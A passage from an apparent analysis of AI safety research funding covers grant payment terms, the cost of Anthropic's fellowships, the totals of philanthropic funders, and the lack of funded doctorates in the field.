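It also normally pays monthly in arrears, after grantees report reaching agreed milestones. A university can easily cover a month's costs, but a small non-profit may struggle. The milestones make it harder to redirect a grant to other work, but they also make it awkward for a committed researcher to drop a project that no longer looks useful.

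Company fellowships go almost entirely to people at the start of their careers. At the current cost of about $127,000 each, Anthropic's roughly 200 fellows would have cost about $25 million, though earlier fellows may have cost less. Anthropic's own senior researchers supervise the fellows, whereas a philanthropist would have to find supervisors elsewhere.

Some of the largest philanthropic totals don't separate professors from younger researchers, so any figure for how the whole field divides its money by career stage would be a guess. *ai safety funder bulletin*, a post on the EA Forum, collects rough totals. Longview Philanthropy, which advises large donors, directed more than $60 million in 2025, over twice as much as in 2024. Macroscopic Ventures planned to give $100 million in 2026, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund $20 million to $40 million. Some of this money may go to other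 causes.

Among the schemes with clear rules, only Schmidt Sciences reserves money for established researchers, and none pays for a whole doctorate. Open Philanthropy and the Future of Life Institute used to fund whole doctorates, but their doctoral fellowships no longer take applications. Not funding doctorates is reasonable for funders who expect general AI by the early 2030s, since new students would barely finish in time. If the experts who expect it around 2050 are right, the field will be short of supervisors in the late 2030s because students are going unfunded now.
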